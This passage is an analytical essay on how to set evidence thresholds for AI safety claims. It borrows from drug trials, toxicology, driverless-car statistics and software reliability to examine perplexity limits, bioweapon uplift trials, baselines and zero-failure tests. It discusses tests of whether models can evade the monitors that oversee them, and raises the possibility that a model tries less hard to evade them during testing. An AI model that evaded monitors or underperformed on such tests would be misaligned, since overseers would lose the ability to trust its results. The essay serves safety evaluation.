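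Toxicologists also know a harmful level, because they raise the dose until some of the animals become ill. AI evaluators can't raise a model's ability until it causes an epidemic, so they have to choose the dangerous level by argument, and the 40 hours in the example is a guess. If the true figure were 20, no allowance for measurement error would correct the mistake.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

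In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a general measure on which developers could base common limits (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Evaluators take the probability *p* it gave to the token that actually came next, and average −ln *p* over the whole text. The result is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. At a loss of 0.90, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%, compared with about 50% at a loss of 0.69.

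Evaluators make this measurement after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on some of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and admitted that he didn't know what they would be. He proposed that developers commit to stopping at an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's chief executive and president backed the idea on November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check it, or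 what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

Loss has some of the qualities of a dose. It applies to every language model and, unlike an exam score, stays informative as models improve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, wrote that loss had held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations misses.

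Companies can't yet compare their figures, though. Each divides text into tokens in its own way, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If the first company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and the second model appears to be on the edge of Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this if everyone used the same text. Somebody independent would have to keep that text secret so that companies couldn't train their models on it.

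A larger objection came from Anthropic's chief science officer on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from trial and error to solve problems and write code. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models:

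| Model | Loss after pretraining | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier. A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. As Faisal reports, Kaplan concluded that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do but not the most, and a safety claim has to establish the most. Similarly, a no-effect level would be useless if another ingredient could make the same dose many times more poisonous.

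Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they were almost three years apart. Over that period, a company could have stayed within a perplexity limit while its models improved enormously. Lorica adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

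Pachocki has a partial answer, because he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Pretraining has also become important again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that this change is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. If the change is real, any safety margin would run out sooner. A margin of 0.02 would last less than seven weeks, compared with about eleven months at the old rate.

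Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measurements. According to Faisal, the first is a score taken after all training is finished, such as the Epoch index. The second measures how much AI is speeding up AI research, and the third directly tests whether models can evade the systems that monitor them. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

The monitoring tests seem to me the best candidate for something like a no-effect level, because evaluators can safely produce the failure they are worried about. They can ask increasingly capable models to do a forbidden side task on an isolated computer, and count how often the monitors miss it. Suppose the monitors miss 0.1% of attempts by a model that scores 150 on the index, 0.5% at 160 and 8% at 170. If the developer will tolerate 1%, the no-effect level is 160. If scores grow by 14 points a year and the developer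 tests every six months, it would subtract the 7 points of growth between tests and go no further than 153 until its monitors improved. Pachocki's milestone could then be a number that the monitors have to reach.

This would still assume that the models tried as hard to evade the monitors as they would outside a test, and that their ability grew at its usual rate. A jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3 would use up the 7 points three times over, so the developer would have to test again after any substantial retraining, even if the next scheduled test wasn't due.

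## Comparison trials and the population compared with

A study on rats can't show how many heart attacks a new drug will cause in patients, and some patients who take the drug would have had a heart attack anyway. Drug companies therefore run controlled trials, in which they assign patients at random to the new drug or to a control group and count the harm in both groups. The control group gets a placebo or an existing treatment. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured.

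In the 1980s, American doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often come before sudden death. Some patients died anyway, as doctors expected of people with damaged hearts. Then researchers compared the drugs with placebos. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebos. A doctor with a few dozen such patients could not have noticed the difference, and without the control group, heart disease would have seemed to be the cause of all 63 deaths.

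In a comparison trial, "safe" means that the treated group did no worse, or not much worse, than the control group. What the claim means depends on who took part and what the control group received.

### Who is missing from drug trials

The patients in a trial are often younger and healthier than the people who will take the drug. Companies tend to exclude people with several illnesses, because their other conditions and medicines make the results harder to interpret. Trials include few very old people for similar reasons. Most trials also exclude pregnant women. This protects the fetus during the trial, but it means that a pregnant woman with epilepsy has to choose a medicine with little evidence about its effects in pregnancy. From 1977 to 1993, the FDA also advised companies to keep most women who could become pregnant out of early trials.

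Spironolactone shows how a trial's finding can be correct for the patients tested but not for those who later take the drug. In 1999 a trial found that it cut deaths from severe heart failure by 30%. The drug can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels, especially in people with weak kidneys. This was rare in the trial, but the trial had excluded people with badly impaired kidneys, and its patients were 65 on average. Doctors in Ontario then prescribed the drug widely to older patients. Among those with heart failure, hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001.

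### The margin for diabetes drugs

No trial can show that a drug adds exactly zero risk, because chance always leaves some uncertainty. Before the trial, a regulator can instead set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest increase in risk over the control group that it will accept. The FDA did this for diabetes drugs in 2008.

Companies once mainly had to show that a new type 2 diabetes drug lowered blood sugar. Mezher's *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (2020) recounts that in 2007 an analysis of earlier trials suggested that the widely used diabetes drug Avandia might cause heart attacks. Heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes, so a drug could control their blood sugar and still shorten their lives. Some safety advocates wanted large heart trials before any approval, while others thought that a drug without warning signs needed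 none. BioCentury's *Diabetes safety test* (2008) described the FDA's response as a compromise between these positions.

The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) sets limits on the risk ratio, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on the drug divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Before approval, the company had to show that the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company generally had to run another trial to show that it was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3 before approval, the company generally didn't need another trial.

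Suppose 20 in every 1,000 control patients have such an event each year. The first limit requires the company to rule out a rate of 36 or more among patients on the drug, and the second a rate of 26 or more. The FDA also looked at the best estimate. An estimate of 1.5 would not have reassured it, even with an upper limit below 1.8. An interval centred on 1.5 that ends at 1.8 starts at 1.25, so the drug would almost certainly be raising the risk.

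The two stages make sense because a narrower interval requires more patients. If a drug adds no risk, a company needs about 120 heart events across both groups for a 90% chance of getting the interval's upper limit below 1.8, and about 610 to get it below 1.3. At 20 events per 1,000 patients a year, the company would have to follow about 6,000 patients for a year to collect 120 events and more than 30,000 to collect 610. The FDA let companies sell a drug while they collected the additional events, but it never took on the burden of proving that the drug was harmful.

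The guidance also tried to correct the choice of patients by asking for older people, people with advanced diabetes and people with some kidney damage. These patients would have more heart events, which would make the estimate more precise, and they were likely to take the drug once it was on sale. An independent committee was to judge each event without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

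### Why the FDA relaxed the rule

By 2016, companies had completed seven large trials of newer diabetes drugs, according to *Updates on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes*. One compared saxagliptin with a placebo in about 16,500 patients and found a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12, which easily met the limit of 1.3. But the patients on saxagliptin also had 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure, which the main count did not include.

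Other results were better than the rule required. Empagliflozin had a ratio of 0.86 and reduced deaths from heart disease by more than a third. Companies had run the trials to meet a federal rule meant to exclude harm, and they discovered a benefit. Doctors now prescribe some of these drugs partly to protect the heart.

In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether the rule was still appropriate. Specialists meeting in Munich that week debated whether such trials should continue, according to the *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*. The FDA had by then lifted its restrictions on Avandia, after a new review of a large trial did not confirm the earlier fear. The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in its draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). None of the trials had found an increase in heart attacks and other events caused by blocked blood vessels, and some had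 found a decrease.

The draft replaced the fixed margin with minimum numbers of patients. It said a company should have at least 1,500 people take the drug for a year and 500 for two years. At least 1,200 should be over 65 or have heart disease or moderate to severe kidney disease. The advisers wanted the FDA to require further trials only when a drug's own data gave cause for concern. We can't tell from the record whether the old rule had been unnecessary or had discouraged companies from developing the more dangerous drugs.

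### Applying a margin to uplift

An uplift trial has the same structure, with access to an AI model in place of the drug and success at the harmless stand-in task as the event.

If 14 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the ratio of the success rates is 1.4. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/14 − 1/100 + 1/10 − 1/100), or about 0.39. Taking 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm and converting back to a ratio gives a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 3.0.

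Since the interval includes 1, the developer can truthfully report that it found no significant difference. But if it had promised beforehand to rule out a doubling, the model would fail, because the same data are compatible with a tripling. A test for a significant difference clears the model unless the trial shows harm, whereas a margin blocks it unless the trial rules out too much harm. Other results can separate the two tests in other ways:

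| Ratio | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Within a margin of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.65 to 3.0 | No | No |
| 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.1 | Yes | No |

The third model definitely helps novices but still passes, because the rule allows that much help. Someone has to defend the choice of 2, as the FDA had to defend 1.3.

A margin also gives a developer a reason to run a larger trial. If the success rates stayed at 14% and 10%, the trial would need about 460 people in each group to bring the upper limit below 2. If the model gave no help and 10% succeeded in both groups, a trial with about 390 people in each would have a 90% chance of passing.

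Even with a margin, a careless trial can make a model look safer than it is. If people in the model group hardly use the model, or people in the control group secretly do, the two groups will perform more alike and the ratio will move towards 1. In an ordinary drug trial this hurts the company, which hopes to show that its drug works, but in an uplift trial it helps a developer who hopes to show that its model adds little. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unauthorised use by the control group and model updates partway through the study among the threats to such trials.

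The same guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about cause and effect. In the example, the matching interval would widen to about 0.5 to 4.2. This would help a developer that relied on the absence of a significant difference, because harm would be harder to establish, but it would make it harder for a developer to meet a required margin.

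### The uplift trials of 2025 and 2026

By July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers to have reported an uplift trial with human participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Each group in the trial had 8 to 10 people. Several larger trials have appeared since.

The most realistic trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. A randomly chosen 77 had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,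 without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The researchers who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The best estimate was therefore that the models slightly reduced people's chances of completing the tasks, but the trial would still have failed a margin of 2 because the interval extends above it.

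The trial was small for its purpose because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the 6% they saw, a trial would have needed roughly 1,400 people for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling, even if the models made no difference. After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get more out of the data. This gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is close to the invented example. People with models also progressed further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

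On one task, growing cells, 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a ratio of 1.25. When 55% of the control group succeed, the ratio can't exceed about 1.8, even if everyone with a model succeeds. A developer that chose this task and a margin of 2 would therefore be almost certain to pass, however much its model helped.

A margin in percentage points has the opposite defect. Five points is a modest increase if 20% of the control group succeed, but a sixfold one if only 1% do. Medical researchers face the same problem when fewer control patients fall ill than they expected. In *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024) recalculated such margins from the rates observed in trials, to see how often the verdict would change. An AI developer should state in advance what it will do if the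 control group's success rate differs greatly from the forecast, as it did in Cambridge.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a trial with computer-based tasks. The trial gave 57 novices questions and design exercises in biology. It randomised only the 47 with technical backgrounds, while the other ten took turns working with and without models. Participants with models answered about 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for those with internet search alone. The odds ratio was 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, so even the low end is well above a doubling of the odds. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, and accuracy was only about 3.4 times as high.

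Both trials used models from about the same period, so better models don't explain the difference in results. Novices could use a lot of the models' information in written tasks, but it didn't detectably increase the number who finished the laboratory work. A developer could therefore support opposite claims by choosing to test written tasks or laboratory work.

The laboratory result may also be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They concluded that a new trial could find more uplift. A drug trial's result doesn't go out of date in this way, because the molecule stays the same.

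Amazon ran the largest study, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, some using an unreleased model and some using only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The study found no material uplift in the biological part, which had 139 participants. It found some for radiological weapons, so Amazon added safeguards before release, and the model then passed a second test.

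Amazon fixed its criteria before the study, which is a strength. But it counted uplift only if the effect was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. The model therefore passed if the result was inconclusive, the reverse of the diabetes rule. The study also corrected for the number of comparisons, a standard precaution against false alarms. This means that the more kinds of harm a developer measures, the stronger the evidence must be for any of them to count. With 20 measures, the usual correction requires each one to reach a significance level of 0.25% instead of 5%.

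Anthropic used another rule in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. It asked biologists with doctorates to write a laboratory protocol, and graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures. The 12 people who used the new model averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 who used an older model averaged 6.6. A control group of six had only the internet, and Anthropic reports that the new model's group did significantly better than the control group. However, Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the new model's group had averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. This threshold is defensible because a protocol with four critical failures won't work, but it means that a clear improvement over the control group has no effect on the verdict.

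The patients left out of drug trials are mostly frailer than average, while the people left out of uplift trials are more skilled or more determined. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks' practice, and Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons covers people with undergraduate science degrees, so neither trial could show that a model stays below it.

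Averages can also hide the people who matter most. Suppose a model does nothing for 99 novices in 100 but enables the other, who would have failed, to succeed. The success rate rises from 10% to 11%, a ratio of 1.1, which looks harmless. An average fairly summarizes how a common drug side effect will affect patients, but when a weapon could kill thousands, the one novice the model helped may account for the whole risk.

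### Driverless cars against human drivers

The clearest practical comparison between an AI system and people comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Human drivers crash often, and police and insurers record the crashes, so the comparison doesn't require recruiting a control group.

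Waymo's researchers first compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that, per mile, the automated driving systems (ADS) had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-recorded crashes than human drivers. A 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

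The human figures need adjusting before such a comparison is fair. People drive many of their miles on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, while Waymo's cars in these studies drove mainly on streets. Including freeways in the benchmark would have made Waymo look worse than it was, so the researchers matched the type of road. They also matched the type of vehicle.

Differences in reporting affect the comparison even more. Waymo must tell the federal government about minor collisions that two human drivers might settle between themselves. The US road safety agency estimates that about 32% of crashes with injuries never reach police records. If those records showed 2 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and Waymo had 1, Waymo's rate would look 50% lower. Adding the estimated missing crashes would raise the human rate to about 2.9, making Waymo's rate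 66% lower.

Both adjustments favour Waymo, so seeing the results with and without them is useful. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* applies stricter and looser assumptions about which crashes would be reported to the police, and uses the same assumptions for driverless and human-driven cars. It compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, but without mileage it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often.

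Insurance claims are another way to avoid the gaps in police records. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles compared the company's liability claims with those of human drivers from the same areas. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

Critics object to that comparison because the average includes drunk, exhausted and teenage drivers, and many old cars without automatic braking. A driverless taxi company arguably ought to do better than a sober professional in a new car, since that is the driver it replaces. Chen and Shladover, researchers at Berkeley, therefore compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers. Waymo's defenders can reply that everyone shares the road with average drivers, and that many passengers would otherwise have driven themselves.

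The insurance study tested part of this objection by also comparing Waymo with people driving the newest cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers. The gap is so large that the choice of benchmark hardly matters here.

The choice of comparison group could change the conclusion when the difference in safety is smaller. If Waymo's injury claims are 8% of the average driver's and 10% of the new-car driver's, new-car drivers must have about 20% fewer claims than average. A rival with 10% fewer claims than the average driver would therefore have about 12% more than new-car drivers. The rival could truthfully advertise that it was safer than the average driver, even if a critic published the comparison with new-car drivers.

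### Which baseline to use for AI

An uplift trial has more possible comparison groups than a driverless car, and they differ more. Suppose that 12% of novices succeed at a task with a new model, and that the other success rates are as follows:

| Comparison group | Success rate | Ratio for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search without AI | 4% | 3.0 |
| The best model of 2023 | 5% | 2.4 |
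| An open model that anyone can download | 8% | 1.5 |
| The developer's previous model | 10% | 1.2 |
| Experts without AI | 40% | 0.3 |

With a margin of 2, and leaving aside chance, the new model fails against the first two and passes against the rest.

In its Frontier Red Team's account of its early trials, Anthropic has argued for internet search as the comparison because a model's usefulness should be measured against "the most easily accessible alternative". This comparison captures everything that AI adds. But it is becoming artificial, because search engines now answer many questions with AI, and a would-be attacker, unlike a control group, is free to use AI tools. Hong and colleagues had to block these tools on both the participants' devices and the network, and 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported using them at times.

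A baseline from a fixed year, such as the 2023 one that Anthropic uses, avoids that problem. But few people now work with the tools of that year, so a trial has to recreate them or guess how people would have done with them. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz quotes the system card as saying that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise, and 14 of 16 in another, thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. These are opinions about how a control group would have done, and people who have just used a tool may be poor judges of how they would have managed without it.

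An open model is the best comparison for deciding whether a particular release makes things worse, because attackers can use the open model whether or not the developer releases the new one. The comparison must test the open model with its safeguards removed, as an attacker would use it. Comparing against open models can also create a conflict of interest, because a company that publishes its own open models raises the baseline against which its later products are judged.

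Comparing a model with experts shows how good the model is, not how much difference it makes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. That result is relevant to Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns replacing scarce experts. An expert baseline is far too lenient for a claim about novices, because the model in the table triples novices' success rate and still looks harmless when compared with an expert who succeeds 40% of the time.

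### When last year's model becomes the baseline

Comparing each model only with its predecessor sets no limit on how far the accepted risk can grow over time. Suppose 4% of novices succeed with internet search in the first year, and each year's new model raises the rate by a factor of 1.4. A regulator that allows a ratio of up to 1.5 against the previous model would accept every one of these increases.

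| Year | Success rate | Ratio to the year before | Ratio to the starting year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 7.8% | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 11.0% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 15.4% | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 21.5% | 1.4 | 5.4 |

Every model passes, although by the fifth year novices succeed more than five times as often as they did at the start. If the regulator had kept the original baseline, the third model would have failed even with a looser margin of 2.

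Medical statisticians call this biocreep. If an old antibiotic cures 90% of patients and a new one may be up to 10 points worse, the new one might cure only 80%. If the next antibiotic then has to match that one, it might cure 70%, and after a few more rounds doctors would be prescribing something little better than a placebo. Regulators guard against this by preferring comparisons with a treatment whose benefit over a placebo earlier trials have established. (Chains of predicates can cause similar drift in medical devices.)

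A changing baseline can make a rule stricter or looser. In the diabetes trials, control patients received the usual care of the day. As that care improved and they had fewer heart attacks, a risk ratio limit of 1.3 allowed fewer extra heart attacks too. Benchmarks for driverless cars should also become stricter as human drivers buy safer cars. Limits on AI misuse become looser, because the control group becomes more dangerous each year as its tools improve.

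A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because every new model will eventually fail a comparison with the tools of 2023, even one that adds nothing to what people can already download. In the example, if the regulator blocked only the fifth model, novices could still use the fourth and succeed 15.4% of the time. To get the rate back to 4%, the regulator would also have to withdraw all the earlier models, which it could not do if anyone had published their weights.

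## What a series of tests without harm can show

A comparison study needs some harm to occur in at least one of its groups. Many safety tests find none: no patient's liver fails, no car kills anyone, or no prompt draws out a dangerous answer. Such a result makes rates of harm above a certain limit unlikely, though it can't show that the rate is zero. Anyone can calculate the limit from the number of trials.

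### The rule of three

Suppose a harm strikes each patient with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each patient escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* patients all escape with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* tests would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/*n* the upper 95% confidence limit, and the formula the rule of three.

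Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three when they read that an operation has had no complications. If none of n patients had a complication, the 95% upper limit on the complication rate is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can therefore be 95% confident only that the death rate is below 6%. The rule works well for more than about 30 patients. With 10 patients, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

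### Harms that drug trials miss

The international guideline ICH E1 covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. Under the American version, FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), about 1,500 people in total take the drug before approval. Usually 300 to 600 take it for six months, and at least 100 for a year.

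If none of the 1,500 suffers a particular harm, the upper limit on its rate is 1 in 500. A harm that affects 1 in 500 patients would go unseen in about 5% of such trials, and would then injure about 2,000 of the first million patients. If a harm equally common appears only after six months, and the trial has 300 long-term patients, there is a 55% chance that none of them will suffer it. If it takes a year to appear and only 100 patients remain, that chance rises to 82%. Even when a case or two does occur, doctors may not recognise the harm, because they can easily put one heart attack down to bad luck.

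The guideline uses the rule of three to show that a harm not seen in 100 patients could still have a yearly rate of up to 3%, and it does not require trials to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. The brain infection that interrupted sales of natalizumab occurred in about 1 in 1,000 patients. A programme of 1,500 patients would have had a 22% chance of missing it, even if all of them had taken the drug long enough for the infection to develop.

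Companies need larger trials if animal studies or related drugs suggest a late harm, or if the drug's benefit is small. European researchers nevertheless judged the usual numbers of patients too low to evaluate long-term safety, according to Medical Xpress's *Studies for approval of new drugs have insufficient patients to evaluate safety* (2013). Regulators still use the guideline, and rely on reports made after approval to find some of the harms that trials miss.

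### Passing the test when the product is safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

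Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, but many of those miles were in taxi service, after the decision to put the cars on the road.

A safe car could also easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74% of the time. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. A developer who plans a zero-failure test therefore needs a product much safer than they claim it is, or a test that allows for a few failures.

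### A million clean prompts

If a developer gives a model one million test prompts and finds no harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3 per million. At a billion prompts a day, that would be 3,000 harmful answers a day. The true number might be zero, but to lower the upper limit to one a day, the developer would need to test three billion prompts without finding a harmful answer.

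The rule also requires independent trials, and AI tests often repeat the same few tasks. If a model fails 30 times at each of 10 hacking tasks, the developer might count 300 clean trials and claim a success rate below 1%. But if success depends mostly on the task, there are effectively only 10 trials, and the model might succeed at up to 26% of similar tasks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' published zero or near-zero results and found such repetition in several. Some reports also gave 0% without the number of trials or a rule for rounding. A score rounded to the nearest whole percentage could hide 4 safety failures in 1,000 trials.

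*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far failures cluster. It used 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to answer every question in a group correctly four times, the average score fell to 85.8%.

If each of those 16 answers had independently had a 97% chance of being right, the average would have been only 61%. The actual figure is higher because the failures concentrate on particular questions. Asking one question 16 times therefore gives a tester much less information than asking 16 different questions. (Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made some model fail, so models probably fail less often in everyday use.)

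### The limits of software testing

Aircraft engineers had faced this problem decades earlier. Some critical equipment on passenger planes had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and two papers in 1993 argued that testing could not establish such a rate for software. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

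AI developers can test faster than aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once. But the same cheap computing lets the public use the model far more than the developer tested it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what a clean test implies about future use. For someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing has this chance of running for a further time *t*:

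*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without harm, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 hours without harm and a 10% chance of another 9,000. By the same calculation, after a million prompts without harm, there is about a 0.1% chance that the next billion will also cause no harm.

Other evidence can improve these odds only if it is very strong. In one of their examples, an engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failure must have more or less believed that it would before the test.

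The formula gives no weight to the possibility that a system can't fail at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that good design practice is evidence for this perfection, not for any particular failure rate. Perfection is plausible for a short program that shuts down a reactor, but much harder to claim for a language model, which normally gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. A developer might still claim it for a barrier around the model, such as the lack of a network connection.

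Fixing each failure as it appears helps less and less over time, because testers tend to find the common faults first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so strictly the count of trials without failure starts again after each change. This is a serious problem for a company that retrains its model every few weeks.

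Testing has become easier since 1993, but Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the doubt is then about whether the test equipment and the grading can be trusted. If an automatic grader recognises only half of a model's harmful answers, a million prompts with no harm detected are compatible with a failure rate as high as 6 per million, instead of 3.

### Safeguards and copies that fail together

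A developer can avoid enormous tests by combining several safeguards, but only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, a classifier misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those answers, and a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the rest. The developer could support each figure with 3,000 clean trials and, if the failures are independent, multiply the figures to get one in a billion.

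Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on ordinary software in the 1980s. Programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. One version's failure suggests that the input is hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

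AI models from different companies show the same pattern. In one group of questions by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant. The models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three only 11 times in total. There is even less reason to treat safeguards as independent when they run on the same underlying model, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) acknowledges about its own design.

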